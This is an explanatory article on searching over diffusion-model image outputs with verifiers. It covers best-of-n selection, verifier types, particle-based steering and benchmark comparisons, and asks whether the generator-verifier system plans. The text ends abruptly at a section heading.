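# Searching over generated images, and where planning and agency sit when a generator is paired with a verifier

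## What an image generator, a verifier and a search loop each do

An image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and people have always generated several and kept the one they like. Two other pieces of software can automate that choice. A verifier, usually another trained model, gives each picture a score. A search loop requests pictures and uses the scores to decide what to keep or try next. This is a form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation during generation without changing the network's weights. Such a system seems to work towards a goal, which raises the question of whether it plans and, if so, which part does the planning.

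Suppose someone asks for a diagram of how to build a bridge in five stages, and the system draws fifty versions and returns the one with the highest score. The word "plan" could apply here in several ways. The diagram depicts a plan, with piers rising from the river in the first panel and traffic crossing the deck in the last, but a photocopy would depict it too. The system also selects a picture of a plan. If the score rewards linework, it may well select a well-drawn version in which the deck hangs in the air before the piers exist. Pursuing the plan is the work of a construction firm, which pours foundations because the piers will need them, finds that one has settled by four centimetres, and changes the next step accordingly. Drawing fifty diagrams does not advance the construction. The system might still pursue a high-scoring picture, but a plan for getting one would concern noise and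 pixels, and would include the piers only as shapes.

Fifty attempts is a reasonable number for a prompt like the bridge diagram, which requires distant parts of the image to agree and the scene to obey physics. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than twenty generators on 801 deliberately difficult prompts with constraints that a grader can check. The best text-to-image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every constraint in 23.9 percent of the tasks. Its success rate was 24.4 percent on tasks where distant parts of an image had to agree, as in a multi-panel comic, and 13.1 percent on tasks where the scene had to obey physical laws such as those of gravity and optics.

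### From noise to picture

Training a diffusion model begins with damage. The training program takes a picture, picks a noise level at random and mixes in that much noise. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the result is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is an array of random numbers of the same size, and αₜ runs from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) down to nearly 0 (hardly anything else). The denoising network receives xₜ and the noise level, along with the prompt in a text-to-image model, and outputs an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that really went in. No verifier takes part in this basic recipe.

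Generation runs the other way. It starts from an array of pure noise, the initial noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, written ε̂, and rearranging the equation above then gives a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

This is the clean-image estimate. The sampler (the procedure that carries out the steps) does not simply stop there, because the first such guesses are poor. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain why: a network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one. At high noise a great many different bridges are compatible with the array, and their average is a blur. So the sampler mixes the estimate with a slightly smaller dose of noise and asks the network again:

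xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · z

As the noise falls, fewer pictures are compatible with the noisy image, so the estimate gets sharper. Early steps set the global structure and later steps add detail, so the division into five panels should be fixed well before the rivets are.

The last term contains z, an array of fresh random numbers, scaled by σₜ. If σₜ is above zero, the sampler is random, and Song and colleagues note that the same initial noise can then lead to very different pictures. If σₜ is zero at every step, only the initial noise is random, because the network is a fixed function. The same initial noise, prompt and settings then always give the same picture. Song and colleagues also found that most high-level features stay the same when the number of steps changes, and that 20-step and 1,000-step pictures from the same noise often differ only in small details.

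Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the network's evaluations are deterministic even when the sampler is random. The starting noise and the noise added along the way therefore together determine the result, so choosing among pictures amounts to choosing among noises. With a deterministic sampler, the fifty bridges correspond to fifty arrays of random numbers, and anyone can recreate version 37 from its array and the original settings.

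The clean-image estimate also gives a verifier something to score before the picture is finished, though this early score may be unreliable. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) warns that images decoded after only a few steps are often still noisy, while most verifiers expect clean ones.

### Why more steps stop helping

Compute is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), where one evaluation is one pass through the denoising network. A sampler that calls the network m times per step over N steps uses m × N evaluations. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference, roughly doubles that number. Ma and colleagues used 30 evaluations per picture with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with downloadable weights. At that rate, generating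 the fifty bridges takes 1,500 evaluations.

Spending the same 1,500 evaluations on one picture with 1,500 steps would be inefficient. Song and colleagues tested their deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using FID, a statistic that compares generated images with real ones as groups (lower is better). FID fell from 13.36 at 10 steps to 6.84 at 20, 4.67 at 50 and 4.16 at 100. Using 1,000 steps, which takes ten times as much computation as 100, lowered it only to 4.04.

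Two errors account for the shape of that curve. First, the path from noise to picture bends, and a sampler follows it in straight segments, which fit more closely when there are more steps. Second, the network's estimate of the direction is slightly wrong, and adding steps doesn't correct it. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that this second error dominates once the steps are small. It also explains why random samplers do badly with few steps but keep improving with many. Fresh noise adds error at each step but partly removes errors from earlier ones. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. The noisiest sampler in the comparison scored 367.43 at 10 steps, where lower is better, but its 3.17 at 1,000 steps beat the deterministic sampler's best score.

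The number of steps at which improvement levels off varies. Ma and colleagues put it at a few dozen for diffusion models in general, but on CelebA, a set of small portraits, the deterministic sampler still improved from 6.53 to 3.51 between 100 and 1,000 steps.

If the initial noise leads to a bridge deck with nothing under it, extra steps will probably make the deck crisper but leave it unsupported. Ma and colleagues used the additional evaluations to search for better initial noises instead, and quality kept rising.

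### What a verifier measures

A verifier is a function that takes an image, and usually the prompt, and returns a number. The number doesn't have to measure quality. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier as a black box, and its experiments include verifiers that measure an image's average brightness or the size of its compressed version. A search for the brightest bridge diagram follows the same procedure as a search for the best one.

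Useful verifiers come in several kinds. An aesthetic predictor estimates how people would rate an image's looks. It does not take the prompt as input, so if the prompt asked for a bridge, an equally beautiful picture of a cathedral would score just as well. Image-text similarity does take the prompt into account. CLIPScore, the standard example, uses a model that represents images and captions in a common space, and measures how close the image is to the prompt in that space. It would score the bridge higher, though Hu and colleagues note that it agrees only weakly with human judgement.

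Another family learns from human choices. Annotators see images for the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training fits a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and the odds that image A is preferred over image B rise as A's lead in score grows. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes three scorers of this type. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings, PickScore on about 500,000 comparisons by users of a public website, and HPSv3 on about a million comparisons.

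Finally, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can answer questions about an image. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes VQAScore as the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the figure shows the text of the prompt. Hu and colleagues split each prompt into separate questions. The model agreed with people 94.7 percent of the time on easy questions, such as whether a photo contains many dice. The researchers warn that direct answers to hard questions, such as how many dice there are, can often be wrong. Their procedure therefore marks the evidence on the image with boxes or lines first and uses an ordinary program to count, which they say makes the grading more accurate.

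How good are the general-purpose scorers at predicting which of two images people prefer? *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) gives figures on two test sets, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Scorer | Kind | Agreement with human preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image-text similarity | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | Learned preference | 63.8 |
| Aesthetic score | Aesthetic predictor | 68.2 |
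| HPSv2 | Learned preference | 72.9 |
| PickScore | Learned preference | 79.0 |

PickScore has some advantage because one of the test sets comes from the same collection as its training data. The aesthetic score ranks third on an average of three types of comparison, but on one of them it was right 50.9 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

None of these scorers is designed specifically to check that a bridge goes up in a possible order. A verifier for that would have to work out from the diagram which parts stand in each panel, whether anything vanishes between stages, and whether the piers come before the deck. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) does something similar for scientific diagrams, converting the generated image back into a graph of parts and connections and comparing it with the correct graph. Such a check would catch the floating deck, but it would cover only the drawing and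 not site conditions such as the riverbed, which an engineer would also want to know about.

Verifiers also use computation, which NFE doesn't count. This matters little when an image takes 30 passes through a large network, but it matters more for some newer generators that need only one. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) worked with single-pass generators in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*. They cut the combined time for generating and verifying by 63.3 percent by replacing a multimodal language model with a verifier that reads the generator's internal activations.

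### The search loop

The search loop can be very short. For the bridge, it draws an array of noise, runs the generator on it, and records the verifier's score for the picture. It does this fifty times and returns the picture with the highest score, a method called best-of-n, with n equal to fifty here. Ma and colleagues define the search algorithm as a function that takes the verifier and the diffusion model as inputs and returns the best initial noise. Cao and colleagues divide the search further, into an operator that chooses among candidates at a single denoising step and a scheduler that spreads the budget over the steps. An engineer can replace any of these pieces without changing the generator's weights.

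In the fifty-version search, the generator starts each run from the prompt and some noise, and no run affects another. The verifier scores one picture at a time and keeps no record of the rest. Only the loop has all fifty scores, but it has no representation of what the pictures show, such as a pier. More elaborate loops use the scores to choose the next noises or to drop unpromising pictures halfway through generation.

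On the whole-system view, the generator, the verifier and the search loop together form the planner. The generator alone is only a source of proposals.

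## Best-of-n: generating many images and keeping the best

Best-of-n draws n images y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator's distribution for a prompt x and returns the one with the highest verifier score r(x, yₖ). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way for language models, and most of the mathematics carries over to images.

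### The chance that a good picture turns up

Suppose that each bridge diagram has a probability p of being right, with the deck supported in every panel. All n diagrams are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each picture has a probability p of 5 percent of succeeding, a batch of 50 contains at least one success about 92 percent of the time, and a batch of 64 about 96 percent. With p at 1 percent, a batch of 50 has only a 40 percent chance. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p pictures, which is roughly 60 when p is 5 percent and 300 when p is 1 percent.

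The p in this formula is the success rate for one prompt, and using an average over many prompts can be badly misleading. For example, a generator might succeed 10 percent of the time on half the prompts in a test set and never on the other half, which averages to 5 percent. With 64 images per prompt, it would succeed on nearly every prompt in the first half but none in the second, and more images could not raise its overall success rate above 50 percent. The formula with the average p predicts 96 percent for 64 images.

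Best-of-n also depends on the verifier picking out a correct picture. A verifier that only answers yes or no might accept 95 percent of correct bridge diagrams and 10 percent of faulty ones. If 5 percent of diagrams are correct, then out of 1,000 it accepts about 48 correct ones and 95 faulty ones. Only about a third of the accepted diagrams are correct, and generating more doesn't change that fraction. A finer score helps only if it separates correct diagrams from plausible but faulty ones. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a vision-language model that rated pictures from 1 to 10. On more than 80 percent of prompts, several pictures tied for first place, and on roughly 30 percent at least twenty did, so the final choice was close to random.

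Where a pass mark makes sense, the loop can generate images until one passes instead of fixing n in advance. If each image has probability p of passing, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or twenty when p is 5 percent. Beirami and colleagues analyse this variant under the name rewind-and-repeat and conclude that it raises the score more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n raises it more for a given departure from the generator's usual output.

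### How far selection moves the distribution

That departure has a standard measure. Anyone who ran the fifty-bridge search thousands of times would get a collection of winners with its own distribution, shifted towards high scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares this new distribution with the generator's original one. For each winner, take the natural logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, then average over the winners. The result, in units called nats, is zero if selection changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n

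KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short if ties are set aside. Give each picture a rank u, the share of the generator's pictures that score no higher than it does. The rank of a single random picture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. The winner of n has a rank below u only if all n pictures do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The winner's density is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes a picture of rank u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

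∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the second integral equals −1/n.

Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues refute this with a generator that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the better output almost always wins, so the divergence levels off at ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) while the formula keeps rising. Their proof of the bound covers generators with finitely many outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs such as images and gives conditions under which it is exact.

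The bound grows slowly, from 2.9 nats for fifty pictures to 5.9 for a thousand. Mroueh shows that if the generator's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ·√(2·KL). That limit is about 2.4 standard deviations for fifty pictures and 3.4 for a thousand, so twenty times the computation raises it by about one standard deviation. A better algorithm can't exceed the limit without moving further from the original distribution.

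The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ also never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a picture at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the generator draws a buildable five-stage bridge once in a million attempts, picking the best of fifty images raises the chance to at most fifty in a million. If the generator never draws one, no value of n will help, because best-of-n only selects from what the generator draws.

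### Three ways to look for better noise

In January 2025, Ma and colleagues published the most systematic early test of these ideas on images. They treated the verifier and the search algorithm as separate design choices and tested combinations of them, comparing three search algorithms.

- **Random search** is best-of-n, with a fresh initial noise for each picture.
- **Zero-order search** starts from one random noise, the pivot. It tries a few noises at a fixed distance from the pivot, generates and scores a picture from each, makes the best one the new pivot, and repeats. This climbs towards higher scores without computing any gradients.
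- **Search over paths** works on partly denoised pictures. It takes several of them, adds different fresh noise to copies of each, and denoises every copy to a point slightly further along than before. The verifier scores the clean-image estimates, the best copies survive, and the cycle repeats until the pictures are finished.

Many verifiers also allow a search that follows the gradient of the score back through the whole denoising process. Ma and colleagues estimated that each iteration of this search takes about three times as much compute, and they found no significant advantage over zero-order search.

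Their first experiments used SiT-XL, a generator that takes a category such as "Arctic wolf" instead of a written prompt. They used existing image classifiers as verifiers, without training them for the task, and kept the picture that the classifier assigned most strongly to the right category. Individual pictures kept improving as the search grew, but the collection as a whole eventually got worse on FID because the chosen pictures became too alike. Ma and colleagues count this as a form of verifier hacking, in which a search raises its score by exploiting the verifier's errors. The other two algorithms had less of this problem because both stay close to a random starting point.

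### What 96 candidates buy

The main experiments used FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Each search had 2,880 function evaluations, enough for 96 candidates at 30 per picture, and the KL bound is about 3.6 nats. Besides the three scorers that served as verifiers, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as an outside grader. It marked each picture out of 100 on five aspects, and they averaged the marks. They also built an ensemble verifier, which ranks the candidates separately by each of the three scorers and picks the one with the best average rank. The table gives the results of random search, with the change from a single picture in brackets.

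| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 (+0.59) | 0.69 (−0.02) | 0.99 (+0.02) | 86.04 (+1.75) |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 (−0.11) | 0.82 (+0.11) | 1.22 (+0.25) | 86.15 (+1.86) |
| ImageReward | 5.81 (+0.02) | 0.74 (+0.03) | 1.58 (+0.61) | 87.09 (+2.80) |
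| Ensemble | 6.06 (+0.27) | 0.77 (+0.06) | 1.41 (+0.44) | 88.18 (+3.89) |

Every search raised its own verifier's score most, as selection guarantees. Searching for good looks slightly lowered the match between picture and text, and searching for text match slightly lowered the looks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor's tendency to score highly stylised pictures well even when they stray from the prompt. The outside grader still rated the results of all four searches above single pictures, and it rated the ensemble's choices highest.

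The outside grader also scored random search highest of the three algorithms, whichever verifier guided the search. With the ensemble, random search scored 88.18, against 87.25 for zero-order search and 86.84 for search over paths. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the two local methods having to improve on mediocre starting points, while random search can sample from anywhere.

With 64 candidates and the ensemble, the grader's mark for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.35 to 93.83, and its mark for originality rose from 67.58 to 75.38. The mark for internal consistency, which covers whether objects fit together in the scene, stayed at 97.04. It had little room to rise, but the result gives no reason to expect that this kind of search would fix a floating bridge deck.

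The verifiers ranked differently on T2I-CompBench, which tests colours, shapes, textures, spatial relations, numbers of objects and complex scenes. With 64 candidates, ImageReward gave the best result in all six categories, for example raising the score for shapes from 0.52 to 0.63 and for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32. The ensemble, which had won on DrawBench, did worse than ImageReward, probably because it includes the aesthetic score. Searching on the aesthetic score alone lowered the results in five of the six categories. Ma and colleagues conclude that no combination of verifier and algorithm is best for every task.

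### A small model with search against a large one without

Search can partly replace model size. Ma and colleagues ran the ensemble search on PixArt-Σ, a much smaller generator than FLUX.1-dev, and compared the results with single images from FLUX. With about 9 percent of FLUX's computation, PixArt-Σ matched FLUX on CLIPScore (0.71) and ImageReward (0.97), and beat it on the aesthetic score and the outside grader's score. With about 2.6 times FLUX's computation, PixArt-Σ beat FLUX on all four measures.

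The comparison has two weaknesses. PixArt-Σ already scored 84.67 with the grader before any search, slightly more than FLUX's 84.29, so the gaps that search closed were in text match and ImageReward. The compute estimate of a tenth may also be too low. Ma and colleagues call their compute figures approximate, and they put the smallest PixArt-Σ setting at 6 percent of FLUX's compute. The grader scores for the 6 and 9 percent settings are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for no search and for four search iterations. If these are the same runs, the figures imply that four extra images added only half the compute of one, when they should have added far more.

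The smaller model also has to be fairly good without search. Among the SiT generators, the middle-sized one with search beat the largest without search when computation was scarce, but the smallest was too far behind for search to make up the difference. This may be because the chance of at least one success stays low when p is close to zero, even if n is large.

Search can also add to the effect of training. Ma and colleagues applied search to a version of Stable Diffusion XL that other researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning had raised the model's PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. However, PickScore was one of the verifiers in that search, so some gain was inevitable.

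### Counting seconds instead of evaluations

Except when comparing models of different sizes, Ma and colleagues measured compute in passes through the generator, which leaves out the time the verifier takes. Rawal and colleagues compared methods by time instead, allowing each up to 300 seconds per prompt. With a small generator, Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, a search that scored and pruned half-finished pictures did marginally better than best-of-n at equal numbers of evaluations. At equal time, best-of-n did better because the other method spent so long on verification. On FLUX.1-dev, the average score over the whole time budget was 0.60 for best-of-n, 0.57 for zero-order search, and 0.51 and 0.44 for two methods that search among half-finished pictures. Those two methods need randomness during denoising, which FLUX's usual sampler lacks, so Rawal and colleagues had to switch samplers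 for them. The switch may have lowered picture quality, which may account for part of the gap.

If breadth matters most, cheaper candidates should help, and Flash-BoN is built on that idea. It generates a large pool of rough drafts, picks the best, and finishes only that one at full quality. The drafts take three shortcuts:

- they stop before the last denoising steps;
- they skip some of the network's layers;
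- they replace some layer outputs with forecasts extrapolated from earlier steps.

An optimiser tunes the combination once per model, which takes about three hours. With randomly chosen settings instead, the drafts were so poor that the verifier could no longer rank them, and the method did worse than plain best-of-n.

Flash-BoN uses a tournament to separate drafts with tied scores. The verifier first rates each draft on its own, and the better half advances. It then compares drafts with similar ratings in pairs and updates their ratings as in chess. Half of those drafts advance, and the verifier compares every pair that remains. Comparing all pairs from the start would give a stronger ranking, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of drafts.

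Flash-BoN needed about 90 seconds on the small Wan model and about 160 seconds on FLUX.1-dev to match the score that plain best-of-n reached in 300 seconds. The advantage was largest on prompts about layout, such as spatial relations, where a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a valid arrangement. It was smaller on counting and fine attributes, which are hard to judge from a draft. The best verifier had about 7 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model made too many mistakes, and a 72-billion-parameter model was so slow that it left time for fewer candidates.

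Rawal and colleagues also measured how varied each method's candidates were, and found a correlation of 0.75 between variety and final quality across methods and models. Variety may not have caused the improvement, because methods with more varied pools also tended to have larger ones. But the correlation is consistent with the mathematics above, in which the gain depends on how widely the generator's scores are spread, so choosing the best image helps little if the generator draws nearly the same bridge from every noise.

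How much the verifier's time matters depends on the generator. *Flash-BoN*'s findings come from large vision-language verifiers, some of them called many times per picture. By contrast, *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports that, for a generator that builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes, verification took a negligible share of the time and the total time for best-of-n grew in proportion to n.

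### Verifiers that read the generator's activations

Verification takes up the largest share of computation when the generator needs only a single pass. Most image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. An ordinary verifier then encodes those pixels again. The verifier of Bucciarelli and colleagues instead feeds the activations of an early layer of the generator directly to a small language model, which predicts whether the picture will fit the prompt. Rejected candidates skip the generator's remaining layers and the decoder.

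The time saved can be used to generate more candidates. Bucciarelli and colleagues compared the two verifiers on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Without selection, a single image was correct 71.6 percent of the time.

| Time per prompt | Ordinary verifier | Verifier reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 2 candidates, 75.4% | 4 candidates, 78.1% |
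| 1,100 ms | 4 candidates, 78.8% | 9 candidates, 80.5% |
| 1,650 ms | 6 candidates, 80.4% | 15 candidates, 80.9% |

The lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5 as the budget grows, because each extra candidate helps less when there are already several. Spending the time on more denoising steps instead did not help, as the same generator scored 72.2 percent with 20 steps and 71.4 percent with 30.

The choice of layer makes a large difference. At 1,100 milliseconds, the seventh layer gave 80.5 percent, while the first gave 71.3, no better than choosing at random. The last layers also did worse than the middle ones, apparently because they encode more surface detail and less content. On a second generator, the new verifier had nearly no advantage. It was ahead by about half a point at three of five budgets and behind by about as much at the other two. Both verifiers were trained on labels from GenEval's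 own grading program, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of prompts, such as one for a bridge in five stages.

### No verdict reaches the generator

In plain best-of-n, the generator finishes all fifty bridge diagrams before the goal has any effect. If an engineer then replaced a preference model with a measure of brightness, a different diagram would probably win, but the fifty diagrams themselves would not change. Best-of-n is therefore the clearest case for the whole-system view. The generator would have produced the same diagrams without the verifier and the loop, so whatever aims at a high score must involve them.

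Under these refinements, the generator still doesn't receive the verifier's scores. In zero-order search, the scores determine which noise the generator gets next, but that noise is an array of numbers like any other. In Flash-BoN, the scores determine which draft gets finished, but nothing in the draft records that it was selected. A verifier that reads the generator's activations also sends nothing back to the generator.

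The same separation limits how much planning plain best-of-n involves. One picture's score doesn't affect how the next is made, so the only decision is which finished picture to keep.

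## Steering the denoising process with a verifier

Best-of-n finishes all fifty bridge diagrams, including those that went wrong as soon as the panels took shape. The clean-image estimate lets the verifier score a picture while it is still partly noise. The search loop can then push the picture towards a higher score, replace it with a copy of a better one, or return to an earlier step and try different noise.

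### The distribution that steering aims for

Many of these methods have the same target. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator draws picture x for a given prompt, and r(x) the verifier's score. The tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

where λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at 1, each point by which one picture leads another in score multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7. With λ at 0, nothing changes. A bridge that the generator never draws has p(x) = 0 and stays at zero whatever its score.

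Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, show where this formula comes from. Suppose an engineer wants a distribution q that has a high average score but stays close to the generator's own, and therefore maximises the average score minus κ times the KL divergence from p. With λ = 1/κ, that quantity equals

κ · ln Z − κ · KL(q ‖ p*)

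for every q. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero only when q is the tilted distribution, so no other choice does better.

To apply the tilt partway through, the sampler needs a forecast of how good the finished picture will be. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, define the value of a half-finished picture xₜ as

Vₜ(xₜ) = (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ]

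where E averages over all the finished pictures x₀ that the generator could reach from xₜ. An ideal steered sampler multiplies the probability of each possible next state xₜ₋₁ by exp(λ · Vₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) and rescales. If it does so at every step, the finished pictures follow the tilted distribution exactly. In practice the values are out of reach, because computing one means finishing the same half-done picture many times over. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) calls steering by such repeated completion prohibitively slow. Steering methods therefore differ mainly in how they estimate the value and what they do with the estimate.

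### Adding the verifier's gradient to each step

Gradient guidance changes the denoising step itself. A random sampler takes the next state from a bell curve with standard deviation σₜ, whose centre μ depends on the network's output. If the value changes roughly in a straight line near μ, multiplying the bell curve by exp(λ · V) only moves its centre, which gives

xₜ₋₁ = μ + λ · σₜ² · ∇V + σₜ · z

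The gradient ∇V is an array the same size as the picture. Each entry is the rate at which the value would rise if the corresponding number in the picture increased slightly.

The early version of this method is classifier guidance, which Jain and colleagues trace to work by Dhariwal and Nichol in 2021. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the desired category. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy picture xₜ given the category y is proportional to p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the method can add the gradient of the classifier's term to the one the network already supplies. Universal guidance, proposed by Bansal and colleagues in 2023, extends the idea to other verifiers by scoring the clean-image estimate.

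The verifier must have a gradient, which rules out an ordinary program that counts the piers in a bridge diagram. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to trace the score back through both the verifier and the denoising network. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tried gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the verifier. The time per picture rose from 2.4 to 20 seconds and the average ImageReward score from 0.187 to 0.668, but the share of correct pictures on GenEval rose only from 44 to 45 percent. Jain and colleagues found that guidance by gradients alone was unstable and often produced images unlike anything the generator draws by itself.

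### Copying and dropping half-finished pictures

Particle methods need only the verifier's scores. They denoise several pictures in parallel, and repeatedly resample, propose and reweight these partly denoised pictures, called particles. Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman-Kac steering, after a formula that connects certain differential equations with weighted random paths.

Suppose four partly denoised bridge diagrams have clean-image estimates that score 0, 0, 1 and 2. With λ at 1, their weights are e⁰, e⁰, e¹ and e², or about 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each weight by their total, 12.11, gives resampling chances of about 8, 8, 22 and 61 percent. The loop draws four diagrams using these chances, with repeats allowed. The best diagram is drawn 2.4 times on average, but has about a 2 percent chance of not being drawn at all. In the proposal step, the generator denoises each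 of the four for a while with its own fresh noise, so copies of the same diagram diverge. The loop then scores them again, computes new weights and starts the next cycle.

Repeated weighting could count the same merit several times. To prevent this, Singhal and colleagues require that the weights from all the cycles, which they call potentials, multiply to the tilt:

G_T · … · G₁ · G₀ = exp(λ · r(x₀))

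One way to satisfy the rule is to reward only the improvement since the last check. With λ at 1, a diagram that starts from zero and scores 0.5, 1.2 and finally 2 gets potentials of e^0.5, e^0.7 and e^0.8, whose product is e². If the rule holds, the particles approach the tilted distribution as their number grows, even if the intermediate scores are poor. Poor scores raise the number of particles needed, however, so this guarantee is of little use to a search with four.

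For text-to-image generation, Singhal and colleagues used a different potential, based on the highest score a particle has reached so far, with a correction at the end. This potential gave better GenEval results than one that rewards improvement, but less varied pictures. They also set λ to 10 and resampled at only five points in 100 steps. With λ that high, the best of the four bridge diagrams would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of being resampled, and chance would matter only between pictures whose scores differ by a few tenths.

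Particles and gradients can also be combined. In a twisted sampler, such as Wu and colleagues' from 2023, gradient guidance proposes each particle's next step, and the particle weights correct for the guidance. The correction multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of its latest step under the original generator, divided by the probability of that step under guidance. A step that guidance has made three times as likely therefore counts a third as much. A correction like this is needed because, as Mattar and Freedman explain, adding up gradient terms from several sources at each noise level does not generally produce the intended distribution. Their own corrected sampler, which handles combinations of several generators, came close to the right answer on bell curves, where the exact answer is known. Their only image tests used handwritten digits.

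Singhal and colleagues compared the options on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | GenEval (%) | ImageReward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 44 | 0.187 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 45 | 0.668 | 20 |
| Four particles | 54 | 0.898 | 8.1 |
| Four particles with gradient guidance | 56 | 1.290 | 55 |

Adding gradients to the particles greatly raised ImageReward, the score the search was optimizing, but raised GenEval by only two points and took nearly seven times as long.

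### A narrow lead over best-of-n

The headline result of Singhal and colleagues is that a small generator with four particles beats a larger one without them. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached 62.9 percent on GenEval. Stable Diffusion XL, with 2.6 billion, reached 55.7 percent, or 58.1 percent after fine-tuning on human preferences. The small model with steering was also faster, at 9.1 seconds against 11.5. But plain best-of-4 would have beaten the larger model too:

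| Generator | One picture (%) | Best of 4 (%) | Four particles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

Most of the gain comes from having four candidates at all. Steering them adds between 0.3 and 2.2 points.

Even that lead disappeared in a later comparison. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) gave each method the computation needed to generate four pictures and again used ImageReward as the verifier. Feynman-Kac steering scored slightly below best-of-4 on GenEval with all three generators they tested, for example 53.1 against 54.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they asked 249 people whether the pictures matched their prompts, steering did worse than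 best-of-4 on two generators and marginally better on the third.

The sampler may explain part of the difference. Resampling needs a random sampler because a deterministic one would turn two copies of a half-finished picture into the same finished picture. Guimarães and Perona used a deterministic sampler for best-of-4 and a random one for steering. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow model, they had to limit the added noise because too much damaged the pictures.

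Their own method drops particles without copying any, so it can use a deterministic sampler. It starts with eight noises, keeps the best four a quarter of the way through, and keeps the best two at the halfway point. This takes as much compute as generating four full pictures. On GenEval, it scored 57.4 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 54.2 percent for best-of-4, and 64.5 percent with XL, compared with 62.9 percent. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two methods tied at 74.7 percent. Starting from more noises seems to have helped more than copying the leading particles.

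### Why scores of unfinished pictures mislead

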